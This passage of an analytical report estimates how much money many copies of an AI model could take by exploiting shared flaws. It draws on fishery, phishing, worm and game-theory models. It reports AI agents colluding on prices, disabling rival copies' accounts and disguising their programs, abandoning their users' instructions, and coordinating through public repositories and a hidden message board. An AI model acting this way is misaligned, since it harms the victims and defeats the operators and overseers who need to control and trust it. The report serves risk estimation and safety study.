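Anthropic observed a wasteful race between AI agents in an experiment that involved no money. The agents had to get their jobs accepted by a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent job requests to the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

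That is about 20,500 requests per accepted job, compared with 46 failed attempts per successful trade on Base. The comparison is loose because one agent may have sent thousands of requests for a single job. But sending more requests could help an agent get ahead with little apparent downside for itself, and when the others did the same, they flooded the system.

Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on rules, but expects the outcome to depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

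It isn't clear how much of the 2.4 million was avoidable waste, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. Anthropic also gives these figures for only one run. An insurer can't use the ratio to predict spending elsewhere, but it is a good reason to test many copies together, because a single copy would have had no other copies to race and might have shown almost no waste.

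### Who pays for the race

Racing reduces what the attackers keep, but the victims don't get any of that money back. The owners of the 200 accounts lose $2.6 million, including repairs, whether the copies spend $1.9 million on racing or nothing. The money spent on racing goes to whoever sells faster access, such as block builders, exchanges and hosting companies.

Racing doesn't protect the owners here, because it doesn't keep away enough copies to leave any accounts untouched. The 316 copies that can still break even make 1,264 attempts, more than six per account. Competition between copies is therefore no reason to shrink the reserve for compensating the owners.

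People who never owned one of the accounts can also lose money. On cheap networks, failed attempts take up space that other users need, which raises everyone's fees. Base processed about 293 million transactions in June 2025. If spam had raised the average fee by a tenth of a cent, senders would have paid about $293,000 more that month. Some of those senders were bots, so other users would have paid less than that.

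An estimate of the total harm should separately list what copies spend racing each other, since neither the total take nor the account owners' losses include it. This spending can keep growing after the total take has levelled off. The thousandth copy, for example, may take nothing from any account and still slow down the network for everyone else.

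## Allowing for refill, patching and detection

In the calculations so far, the 200 accounts held $2 million at the start and received nothing more. Real owners pay money in again, other people open new accounts, and somebody eventually repairs the flaw. An estimate that covers several months therefore has to separate a one-time grab, in which copies take what is there at the start, from a sustained harvest, in which they keep taking what arrives later. The starting pool limits the grab, and the refill rate limits the harvest:

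total take over a period ≤ pool at the start + everything that refills it during the period.

If at most $500,000 can arrive each month, the copies can take no more than $2 million + 12 × $500,000 = $8 million in a year, however many of them there are.

### A pool that grows back

Herley and Florêncio based their 2008 model of phishing on Gordon's fishery. In their notation, *X* is the pool, meaning all the dollars that phishers could take. Left alone, it grows by *f*(*X*) dollars a month. Growth is slow when the pool is small, speeds up as it fills, and stops when it reaches its limit. Phishers who put in a total effort *E* take a harvest of *H*(*X*, *E*) dollars a month, so the pool changes each month by

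*f*(*X*) − *m* × *H*(*X*, *E*).

The factor *m* is at least 1 because a theft removes the stolen dollar from the pool and may put other dollars out of reach, as when the victim changes a password or becomes more careful with other accounts. The pool stays level when the harvest equals *f*(*X*) ÷ *m*. If phishers keep taking more than that, the pool shrinks.

Herley and Florêncio leave the growth curve general. For the accounts, suppose the pool cannot exceed $2 million and regrows logistically at a rate of 1 a month:

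*f*(*X*) = *X* × (1 − *X* ÷ $2 million).

A pool of $100,000 then grows at $95,000 a month and a pool of $1 million at $500,000, the fastest possible rate. A full pool does not grow. Suppose also that each copy takes 2 percent of what remains each month, and that *m* is 1. With *N* copies, refill and harvest balance when the pool is $2 million × (1 − *N* ÷ 50), which gives a steady harvest of

$40,000 × *N* × (1 − *N* ÷ 50) a month.

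| Copies | Pool that remains | Steady monthly harvest | Monthly harvest per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.96 million | $39,200 | $39,200 |
| 10 | $1.6 million | $320,000 | $32,000 |
| 25 | $1 million | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| 40 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $8,000 |
| 48 | $80,000 | $76,800 | $1,600 |
| 50 or more | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Forty copies harvest no more than ten, because they keep the pool so low that little grows back.

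The owners still lose money despite the zero in the last row. If 50 copies start on a full pool, the pool shrinks gradually, and after n months it holds $2 million ÷ (1 + n). After a year about $154,000 is left, and the copies have taken about $5.1 million.

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) finds the same gradual decline at the threshold of a similar model, in which AI search engines use websites to answer questions without sending visitors to them. The engines remove no pages, but publishers lose the income that pays for new ones. Thefts could reduce refill in the same way if people who hear about them stop depositing money. This effect would be separate from *m*, which covers money already in the pool.

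### Cheaper copies and the sustained harvest

Under open access, operators add copies as long as the average copy brings in more than it costs. If a copy costs $8,000 a month, entry stops at 40 copies, when the harvest and the total cost are both $320,000 a month. If the cost falls to $1,600, entry continues to 48 copies and the sustained harvest drops by about three-quarters, to $76,800. A single owner of all the copies would run far fewer.

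Herley and Florêncio count what a phisher could have earned doing something else as part of the cost of phishing. People with poor alternatives therefore keep phishing after others give up. For an AI copy, the comparable cost is what the operator spends on computing power plus any profit given up by not using that computing power for other work.

A more effective copy has much the same effect as a cheaper one. Entry stops when a copy's monthly share of the pool is worth what the copy costs, so the remaining pool is the cost divided by the share. With a cost of $8,000 and a share of 2 percent, that is $400,000. If a better model took 4 percent a month at the same cost, the remaining pool would be $200,000 and the harvest $180,000. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley similarly says that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

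These falls apply only after the pool has settled. Starting from a full pool, 40 copies take about $1.19 million in the first month and 48 copies take about $1.35 million. A surge of 1,000 copies would remove nine-tenths of the pool within four days and take about $2.05 million in total. An insurer who covers a sudden attack should raise its loss estimate when copies become cheaper, even if cheaper copies reduce the amount taken in the long run.

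The value of *m* matters in a similar way. If *m* were 2 in this example, entry at $8,000 would stop at 20 copies and the harvest would be $160,000, half as much. Herley and Florêncio say that *m* hardly affects their analysis, which is true of the general shape of the curve. An upper bound on the harvest from a surge should use *m* = 1, because most victims have no time to become more careful.

The harvest also falls only if a smaller pool refills more slowly. Suppose instead that employers pay $500,000 in wages into the accounts each month, whatever the balance. About 62 copies taking $8,000 each or 312 copies taking $1,600 each would then harvest the same $500,000. A reader commenting on *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) objected that people will keep coming to fish if somebody keeps restocking the pond. An insurer who does not know how the refill rate depends on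 the remaining pool should assume the highest rate the owners could plausibly sustain.

### Objections to the phishing model

Phishing was still fairly new in 2008, so it might not have reached the point where revenue equals cost. Herley and Florêncio reply that people exploit lucrative opportunities quickly. English privateers made unusually high profits robbing Spanish and French ships after 1625, but newcomers competed those profits away within four years, despite the danger and poor information. News of gold in the Klondike reached Seattle in July 1897. More than 100,000 people set out in the next six months, and the gold was largely gone by the summer of 1899.

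Operators can add AI copies much faster than prospectors could reach the Klondike. But an exploit may last only a few days before somebody fixes the flaw, which is too short for an equilibrium to form. In that case, the starting pool is a better guide than the steady harvest to how much the copies can take.

Another objection is that phishers might still have been on the rising part of the curve, where more effort brings more money. Herley and Florêncio answer that new phishers would keep joining past that point unless something kept them out or the cost was so high that phishing would lose money even at the peak. They doubt that many profitable victims remained untouched, since Gartner had estimated that 66 percent of the population had already received phishing emails.

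That figure is weak evidence, because receiving an email does not make a person harder to deceive or leave less money to steal. The exception for high costs also matters a great deal for AI. If a copy costs $32,000 a month, entry stops at 10 copies, which harvest $320,000 in total. Reducing the cost to $20,000 raises the harvest to $500,000, and reducing it further lowers the harvest. To predict how cheaper copies will change the harvest, an insurer has to know whether the current cost is above or below the level at which the harvest peaks.

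Herley and Florêncio consider the remaining objections to the model less serious. Low-level drug dealing suggests that unskilled crime pays badly as long as there are enough recruits, even though the law deters some people. Revenue and cost are still equal at some level of effort, though costs may not rise in proportion to effort. Some phishers have automated nearly everything, which only means that their costs are low.

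Herley and Florêncio argue against expecting losses to rise and fall in cycles, as predator and prey populations can. They say such cycles arise because predators increase only through births, whereas phishers can join or leave at any time. Their argument applies even more strongly to AI copies, since an operator can start or stop them within minutes.

To explain why people keep phishing despite poor returns, Herley and Florêncio point to gamblers hoping for a lucky break and newcomers who believe stories of easy money. They suggest that experienced phishers can earn more by selling tools to these newcomers than by using the tools themselves. Operators of AI copies could make the same mistake and run more than the break-even number of 40 copies at a loss, so an estimate should not treat that number as a limit on how many copies will run.

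They respond to reports of huge losses by arguing that the underlying surveys are unreliable. Besides the errors that led to their own estimate of $61 million a year, they cite a survey of identity theft that excluded a claimed loss of $485,000 because the person's answers did not seem consistent with so large a sum. Including that one claim would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

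### What has happened to fraud losses

Herley and Florêncio thought total phishing losses were probably falling, because better technology kept lowering the cost of an attack. Losses reported to the US authorities have since risen sharply. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in one category.

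| Year | All reported losses | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Phishing and spoofing losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

Complaints in this category fell by 36 percent while losses grew more than elevenfold, so the number of complaints was a very poor guide to how much thieves took. The category is also too narrow to answer the whole question, since many investment and impersonation frauds also start with a deceptive message.

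These figures avoid the scaling problem of surveys because the FBI only adds up complaints. People can still exaggerate, and many victims never report. A greater willingness to report could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it, because complaints of all kinds rose by 27 percent between 2020 and 2025 while losses grew about fivefold.

The US Federal Trade Commission has also testified that reported scam losses have risen by nearly 430 percent since 2020 (The Daily Hodl, 2026). The main cause was a sharp increase in the number of people who reported losing $100,000 or more. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives the 2025 total, which should not be added to the FBI's $20.9 billion because the commission's database includes reports from other government agencies.

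The commission also estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses. That is nearly twelve times what the FBI counted for the same year. The estimate depends on how many victims don't report their losses, which is hard to observe, so it suits a worst case better than a forecast.

The pool has probably grown as well. Victims can now send cryptocurrency directly to a thief without using mules, and the FBI links $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses to cryptocurrency. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, thieves can also take more than a victim's balance by showing fake profits and offering loans to get the victim to invest more. FBI agents stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000 and another from borrowing $400,000. According to the FTC, losses in some impersonation scams are often limited only by the money available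 to the victim.

These cases also weaken the assumption that a theft makes its victim warier. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them had not realised they were being deceived. Until victims find out, an early payment may lead to a larger one, so *m* could be below 1 for this kind of fraud.

A larger pool alone would not explain a fivefold rise if fraud had reached the model's equilibrium. If the limit on the running example's pool triples to $6 million, operators at $8,000 per copy still add copies until only $400,000 remains, and the harvest rises from $320,000 to about $373,000. Doubling the refill rate instead would double the harvest to $640,000. Refill may therefore have sped up, or fraud may not have reached equilibrium.

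Costs may also have been high enough to keep some frauds on the rising part of the curve. Investment fraud can require long conversations with each victim. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes with trafficked people as forced labour, which is very different from the open, low-skill trade that Herley and Florêncio described. If conversation is the main cost, AI could raise the harvest by reducing that cost.

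There is some evidence that AI makes phishing more effective. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants. When an AI system researched each recipient and wrote them a personal message, 54 percent clicked a link, the same share as for messages by human experts. Only 12 percent clicked a link in generic messages. A click alone does not lose the victim any money, and the models are now old, so the experiment gives no estimate of losses.

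The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of these losses. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, so the true share could be much higher. But the $893 million also includes losses that would have happened without AI. The official figures do not show whether AI caused the rise, but they are a good reason not to lower an upper bound on the theory that cheaper attacks bring in less money.

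### Flaws that owners repair

A pool of unpatched computers shrinks when copies take the machines over and also when owners install the fix. Early internet worms, programs that spread from one machine to the next by themselves, show how quickly such a pool can run out. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread of the Code Red worm in July 2001. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, that share grows at a rate of

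*K* × *a* × (1 − *a*) per hour.

They estimated *K* at 1.8, meaning that each infected machine at first infected about 1.8 others an hour. When the worm had reached 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, nine out of ten attempts on vulnerable machines hit one that was already infected, so the rate had fallen to 0.18. The total number of infected machines grows slowly at first, then very rapidly, and then levels off, forming an S on a graph. It takes about two and a half hours to go from 1 percent to 50 percent, and the same again to reach 99 percent.

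When Code Red became active again in August, *K* was only 0.7. Since *K* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues concluded that a little over 60 percent of the originally vulnerable machines no longer were. The first attack had led many owners to repair their machines.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for owners to react. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Growth slowed after a few minutes, partly because the infected machines had used up much of the network capacity.

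A worm gains a new attacker with every infection. Copies of an AI model would gain attackers this way only if they could run on the computers they took over or use them to attack others. If the operator runs a fixed number of copies, the total number of computers taken over rises fastest at the start instead of following an S-shaped curve.

Repair then competes with the copies for the remaining machines. If copies take over a fraction *c* of the vulnerable machines each month and owners repair a fraction *p*, both at a constant rate, the copies eventually reach a share of

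*c* ÷ (*c* + *p*).

If each copy takes 2 percent of the remaining machines a month, *c* is 0.02 × *N*. The table assumes that nobody connects new vulnerable machines.

| Copies | Share they reach if owners repair half the remaining machines each month | Share they reach if owners repair half each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 87% |

Faster repair helps a lot against ten copies but only a little against a thousand. Against many copies, the number of owners who have installed the fix before the first attack matters more.

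Published figures suggest that owners have been losing this head start. The security firm Mandiant found that flaws attacked in 2018 and 2019 were first exploited an average of 63 days after a fix came out. For flaws attacked in 2023, the average was five days. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit. At that pace, 94 percent of the flaws would remain unfixed after five days, compared with 45 percent after 63 days.

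These figures come from different samples and predate the AI models in the recent tests, so the calculation is only a rough illustration. An insurer should replace them with the current patching records of the organisations it covers. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest owners take, and their machines make up most of the targets left when later copies arrive.

AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks. Linux developers already fix about four times as many catalogued flaws in each kernel release as they used to. But a computer stays vulnerable until its owner installs the new version, and a published fix may show attackers where the flaw is. Faster bug fixing therefore shrinks the pool of vulnerable targets only if owners also install fixes faster, which the number of fixes does not measure.

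### Trading signals that stop paying

In arbitrage, other traders use up the available profit by trading on the same price pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that earlier research had linked to later stock returns. Portfolios based on these characteristics earned 26 percent less after the original data ended, and 58 percent less after publication.

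The 26 percent is an upper limit on how much of the original result came from chance patterns in the data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns and traded on them. Returns fell less for stocks that were risky or hard to trade. This is similar to open access, since traders stop closing a price gap once the remainder no longer covers their costs.

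Later evidence suggests that publication does not have this effect everywhere. In *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), Jacobs and Müller examined 241 such patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. An insurer should not assume that copies will quickly exhaust a trading opportunity just because someone has published it.

The 58 percent is also a fall in the return per dollar invested, and the total take can grow even as that return falls. If a pattern earned 1 percent a month on $10 million before publication, traders gained $100,000 a month. If it earns 0.42 percent on $30 million afterward, they gain $126,000.

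### Thefts that raise the alarm

An early theft can also prevent later copies from stealing from the same targets by alerting a bank or a system's owner. In March 2025, a senior citizen in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent bank account while trying to buy a property. The FBI arranged for banks to freeze the account. In April, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account after receiving a deceptive email. The receiving bank already knew about the fraud and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the payment.

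A small example shows how such an alarm limits the total. Suppose each theft from the 200 accounts has a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody, and it then takes two days to close the flaw. On average, the alarm comes with the twentieth theft, whether one copy or many copies carried out the first nineteen. If each copy empties one account a day, the expected number of thefts is about

20 + 2 × *N*,

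as long as there are enough accounts left.

One copy would take about $220,000 over three weeks. Ten copies would take $400,000 in four days, and 50 would take $1.2 million in less than three days. Ninety copies would be expected to take $1.93 million, nearly the whole pool. More copies trigger the alarm sooner, but they also take more while the defenders respond. Any copy that starts after the flaw is closed takes nothing.

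Detection therefore protects best against copies that start one after another. Criminals who take over bank accounts already make many transfers at once. The FBI describes cases with 50 or more, sent to different recipients at several banks, so a warning about one transfer has little chance of stopping the rest.

Recovery can still reduce what thieves keep. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 percent. But that equals only about 3 percent of all losses reported that year, so applying the 58 percent to every theft would greatly overstate how much victims get back.

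An alarm can also limit gains that one copy can take without leaving less for the others, as it did when Hugging Face locked the attacking agents out. An upper bound depends on the delay between the first theft and the point when the exploit stops working everywhere, including the time needed to notice the theft, find the flaw and reach every owner. An insurer can measure this delay in a drill by letting one copy attack a test account without warning the people who would have to respond.

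## Deciding whether the copies act as rivals or as one

If 50 copies use the same exploit for 50 different customers, and each customer keeps what their own copy takes, the copies are rivals, and each gains by reaching an account before the others. If all 50 work for one operator, the operator doesn't care which copy empties an account, so the best plan is to divide the accounts among them. Copies with different owners can also act as one if they make a deal, or if the model gives weight to other copies' gains.

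The estimates of racing costs and of the harvest under open access both assumed that the copies act as rivals. Before relying on those estimates, an insurer has to decide whether the copies act as rivals or as one.

### What dividing the targets adds

If copies divide the 200 accounts among themselves, no two of them waste an attempt on the same one.

| Copies | Take if they choose at random | Take if they divide the list | Gain from dividing |
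|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $366,000 | $400,000 | $34,000 |
| 50 | $1.27 million | $2 million | $730,000 |
| 100 | $1.73 million | $2 million | $270,000 |
| 1,000 | Almost $2 million | $2 million | Practically nothing |

The gain from dividing the list is largest at 50 copies, just enough to cover the whole list. Dividing it brings the total take closer to the full pool but never above it, so an upper bound set at the full pool already allows for perfect coordination.

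With 1,000 copies, coordination changes the net take after running costs. Rivals that race for every account lose $900,000 between them. A single operator could switch off 950 copies, avoid the race and keep $1.95 million.

### One owner and a pool that refills

When the accounts refill, the number of owners can also change how much the victims lose. In the refill example, each copy costs $8,000 a month and takes 2 percent of the remaining money. Once the pool has settled, *N* copies earn a monthly profit of

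$40,000 × *N* × (1 − *N* ÷ 50) − $8,000 × *N*.

A single owner's profit is highest at 20 copies, which harvest $480,000 and cost $160,000, leaving $320,000. Under open access, operators keep adding copies until there are 40 and nobody makes a profit. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces the single-owner case to a 1955 paper on fisheries by the economist Anthony Scott. A sole owner takes into account how today's catch reduces tomorrow's, because the owner bears all of that loss.

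An owner who shares the pool with a few others counts only their own copies' share of the loss. If each owner adds copies until one more would lower their own long-run profit, the results are as follows.

| Owners | Copies in total | Monthly harvest | Running cost | Profit of all owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $480,000 | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| 3 | 30 | $480,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
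| 9 | 36 | $403,200 | $288,000 | $115,200 |
| Open access | 40 | $320,000 | $320,000 | $0 |

The victims lose 50% more to a single owner than under open access, because the owner leaves enough money in the accounts for them to refill quickly. Open access takes more when copies are expensive. At $20,000 a month per copy, it supports 25 copies that harvest $500,000, while a single owner would run 12 or 13 and harvest about $375,000. In this example, open access causes the larger loss once a copy costs more than about $13,300 a month, so an insurer should calculate both cases.

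The owner also holds back only if they expect the flaw to last. An owner who expects the bank to fix it next week would use many copies at once rather than leave $1.2 million in the accounts for later.

### Why copies that think alike still collide

An operator can divide the list of accounts by telling each copy which ones to take. Without such an instruction, sharing a model can make overlap more likely, because two copies that have the same information and reason in exactly the same way will pick the same account. To pick different ones, they need a label, a random draw or a message.

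In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one model ten steps to collect eight targets. At each step, both copies chose a target simultaneously, without communicating, and a target counted only if exactly one of them chose it. With randomness switched off, no pair collected all eight, even when the instructions called one copy Leader and the other Follower. After each collision, both copies changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

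The labels failed because nothing connected them to particular targets. Numbering the copies from 1 to 50 helps only if a rule also links the numbers to targets, for example by giving copy 1 the first four accounts and copy 2 the next four. Yuan and colleagues then had the copies work out whether they needed to divide the targets and, if so, use their roles to do it. With some randomness allowed, pairs using this method succeeded in 99.3 percent of trials, compared with 40.7 percent for pairs using ordinary reasoning. Copies that have labels and a prompt to look for a rule therefore don't need an operator to write one.

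Random draws help less in this test. Two copies that draw from the same eight targets have at most a 7/8 chance of choosing different ones. If they succeed, they face six targets, then four, then two. Their chance of finishing without a collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27 percent.

Perfect separation becomes very unlikely with more copies. If 50 copies each picked one of 200 accounts at random, they would all pick different ones about once in 800 tries. But thieves don't need perfect separation, and copies that choose at random still take 64 percent of the pool in the running example. A benchmark that fails a pair for a few collisions therefore makes random choice look less effective for theft than it would be.

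Copies can also recognise the problem and still not solve it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.5, in a game where two players must settle on the same lever but see the levers numbered differently. The model saw that if both players switch to the other's lever they will keep swapping, so exactly one should move. Its rule was to start with lever 1, switch to the other player's lever if its number was higher, and otherwise stay. The different numbering helps only if it leads one player to move and the other to stay, but under this rule both do the same thing. Unless both start on the same lever, each sees a higher number and they swap places. Each then sees a lower number and stays, so they never meet.

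### How often copies agree when they should differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with people. Each participant answered open questions, such as naming a city, and earned a reward either for matching another participant's answer or for differing from it.

| Pair | Same answer when matching pays | Same answer when differing pays |
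|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 72% | 27% |
| Two people | 31% | 3.5% |

The models responded to the incentive, but not nearly enough. An agreement rate of 27 percent is about what would result if half the copies gave the same answer and the rest gave widely varying answers. Asking a model to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random improved its performance, so an operator can easily reduce the overlap this way. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

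In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single rounds without communicating and told each that the other player was running the same model. In games that reward different choices, several small models scored close to the worst possible result. Two large commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Copies that choose independently from the same probabilities can do no better on average than an even random draw, so these copies probably had something to tell them apart, possibly their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

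The researchers tested only the smaller models in groups of four to six, because the commercial ones would have cost too much. Most of the smaller models did worse with larger groups and more options. It remains unclear whether a stronger model could divide 200 accounts among 50 copies without labels.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Copies could also avoid a wasteful race by reasoning about one another. Suppose two copies with separate owners go after the same $10,000 account. Each can spend either nothing or $2,500 on speed. The copy that spends more wins, and if they spend the same amount, the winner is random. The table gives one copy's average profit.

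| | The other copy spends nothing | The other copy spends $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| This copy spends nothing | $5,000 | $0 |
| This copy spends $2,500 | $7,500 | $2,500 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy earns more if it spends, no matter what the other does, but both earn more if neither spends than if both do. In the twin version of the dilemma, the players are exact copies.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Because they will reach the same decision, each should choose the option that pays more when both choose it. Here, that means spending nothing and earning $5,000 instead of $2,500. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

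A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by what it causes, would reply that the two copies run separately, so neither can change what the other decides. Spending raises this copy's profit from $5,000 to $7,500 if the other copy spends nothing, and from zero to $2,500 if the other spends $2,500. The philosopher David Lewis defended this reasoning in 1979, arguing that similarity between the players gives each of them evidence about the other's choice but no control over it.

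Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the other's can calculate how similar the copies need to be. If *q* is the probability that both make the same choice, spending nothing is worth $5,000 × *q*, while spending is worth

$2,500 × *q* + $7,500 × (1 − *q*).

Restraint is better when *q* is above 75 percent. *q* could easily be lower than that for copies with different instructions or very random output.

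Superrationality doesn't tell the copies which accounts to take, because their choices need to differ. Hofstadter discussed a similar puzzle, in which a person wins a billion dollars by being the only one of 20 people to send a telegram. None of them can deduce that they should be the one to send it. The best they can do is each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which results in exactly one telegram about 38 percent of the time.

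An insurer only needs to find out how the model behaves, not settle the philosophical dispute. The evidence so far is mixed. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several larger models always cooperated with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma. But they also cooperated with other large models, so recognising a twin can't be the whole explanation. When paired with a small model that defected, they defected too. Anthropic ran a repeated version in which agents that could talk to one another all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies that reason alike can therefore all cooperate or all defect.

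### Copies that fix prices

Copies with separate profits can also cooperate by watching one another. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still colluded, using a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

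If the 50 copies that each hold the same stolen customer list kept the price up as these agents did, their combined revenue could come much closer to the $200,000 limit. An estimate based on a price war could therefore be far too low.

Whether prices stay high also depends on how the operator sets up the agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and chose one price each round could keep prices high. In another set-up, agents saw only a summary of past results and updated a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 rounds. When these agents competed with one another, prices fell towards the competitive level.

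The two set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference is the cause. Even so, a test of a model in one set-up is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another.

### Three copies on one server

Copies of the same model can also work against each other when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

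The copies soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own programs as another copy's work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy won by locking out the others or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these a copy first locked the others out and later restored their access.

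In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. When the Rust version won in one such run, the losing copies abandoned their own users' instructions and let it take over. Copies run by operators who have never met could therefore cooperate, even if each operator expects their copy to compete. The server held no money to divide, so the 98 percent figure doesn't estimate how often copies would agree to share stolen funds. Still, the result makes it unsafe to base an upper bound on the net take on rivalry between separately owned copies.

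### Sharing a resource that grows back

A single owner of all the copies profits by leaving some money in the accounts so that they can refill. Copies without a common owner would have to agree to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can, using GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

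Together, the five copies can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the resource within a few months, many in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs. Among the more successful models, copies that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 percent more. When a copy whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o copies that had been cooperating, the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33 percent.

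A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons, while a group that takes 50 tons every month catches 600 tons in a year. If the fish were money in other people's accounts, the more restrained group would do six times as much damage. Most studies of this kind count sustained cooperation as success, so an insurer has to read their better results as larger losses.

Piatti and colleagues also added to each copy's memory a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. The added sentence is close to Hofstadter's reasoning, but it also gave the copies the sustainable amount, so part of the improvement may come from not having to calculate it.

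Newer models can fail too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) draw electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each copy had to maintain its own supply, and none could communicate. Copies of all three models preserved the reserve when it could replace what they needed. When their combined need was 20 percent more than the reserve could replace, the copies drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

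The copies could have avoided this by using less. In calculations under the same rules, a single planner kept the reserve healthy, and so did four self-interested users who gave enough weight to the future. The copies therefore did worse than far-sighted rivals would have. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but not for the other two.

Better instructions can change the result even when the copies can't communicate. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with five copies under that condition. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted an average of 27 percent of the 12 rounds and yielded 155 units. When each copy tried to predict the others, the resource lasted 32 percent of the rounds and yielded 207 units. It still ran out early because a copy that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When the instructions led the copies to treat the resource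 as something to divide, it lasted 85 percent of the rounds and yielded 400 units. Yuan and colleagues were testing their own method, but the difference is large.

Letting copies make rules can also help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed and voted on rules for a shared fishery. When fish were plentiful, this raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support all five. Copies stealing money don't each need a minimum share, since a copy that gets nothing can stop, so the result for plentiful fish is probably more relevant.

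### Signs an insurer can check

The most useful sign is who pays for the copies and who receives what they take. Fifty customer accounts may belong to one operator, so an insurer should trace payments instead of counting accounts. If the copies share an operator, it is safest to assume that they divide the targets instead of racing each other for them, since the operator can arrange this with a few lines of instructions.

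Shared memory or a channel between copies also makes coordination more likely. An insurer should look for private messages, shared files, public code repositories and any price list or ledger that all the copies can read. The absence of an official channel is weak evidence that the copies can't coordinate. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and using accounts that other agents had created. He also notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a second message board after OpenAI cleared the first without noticing what it was.

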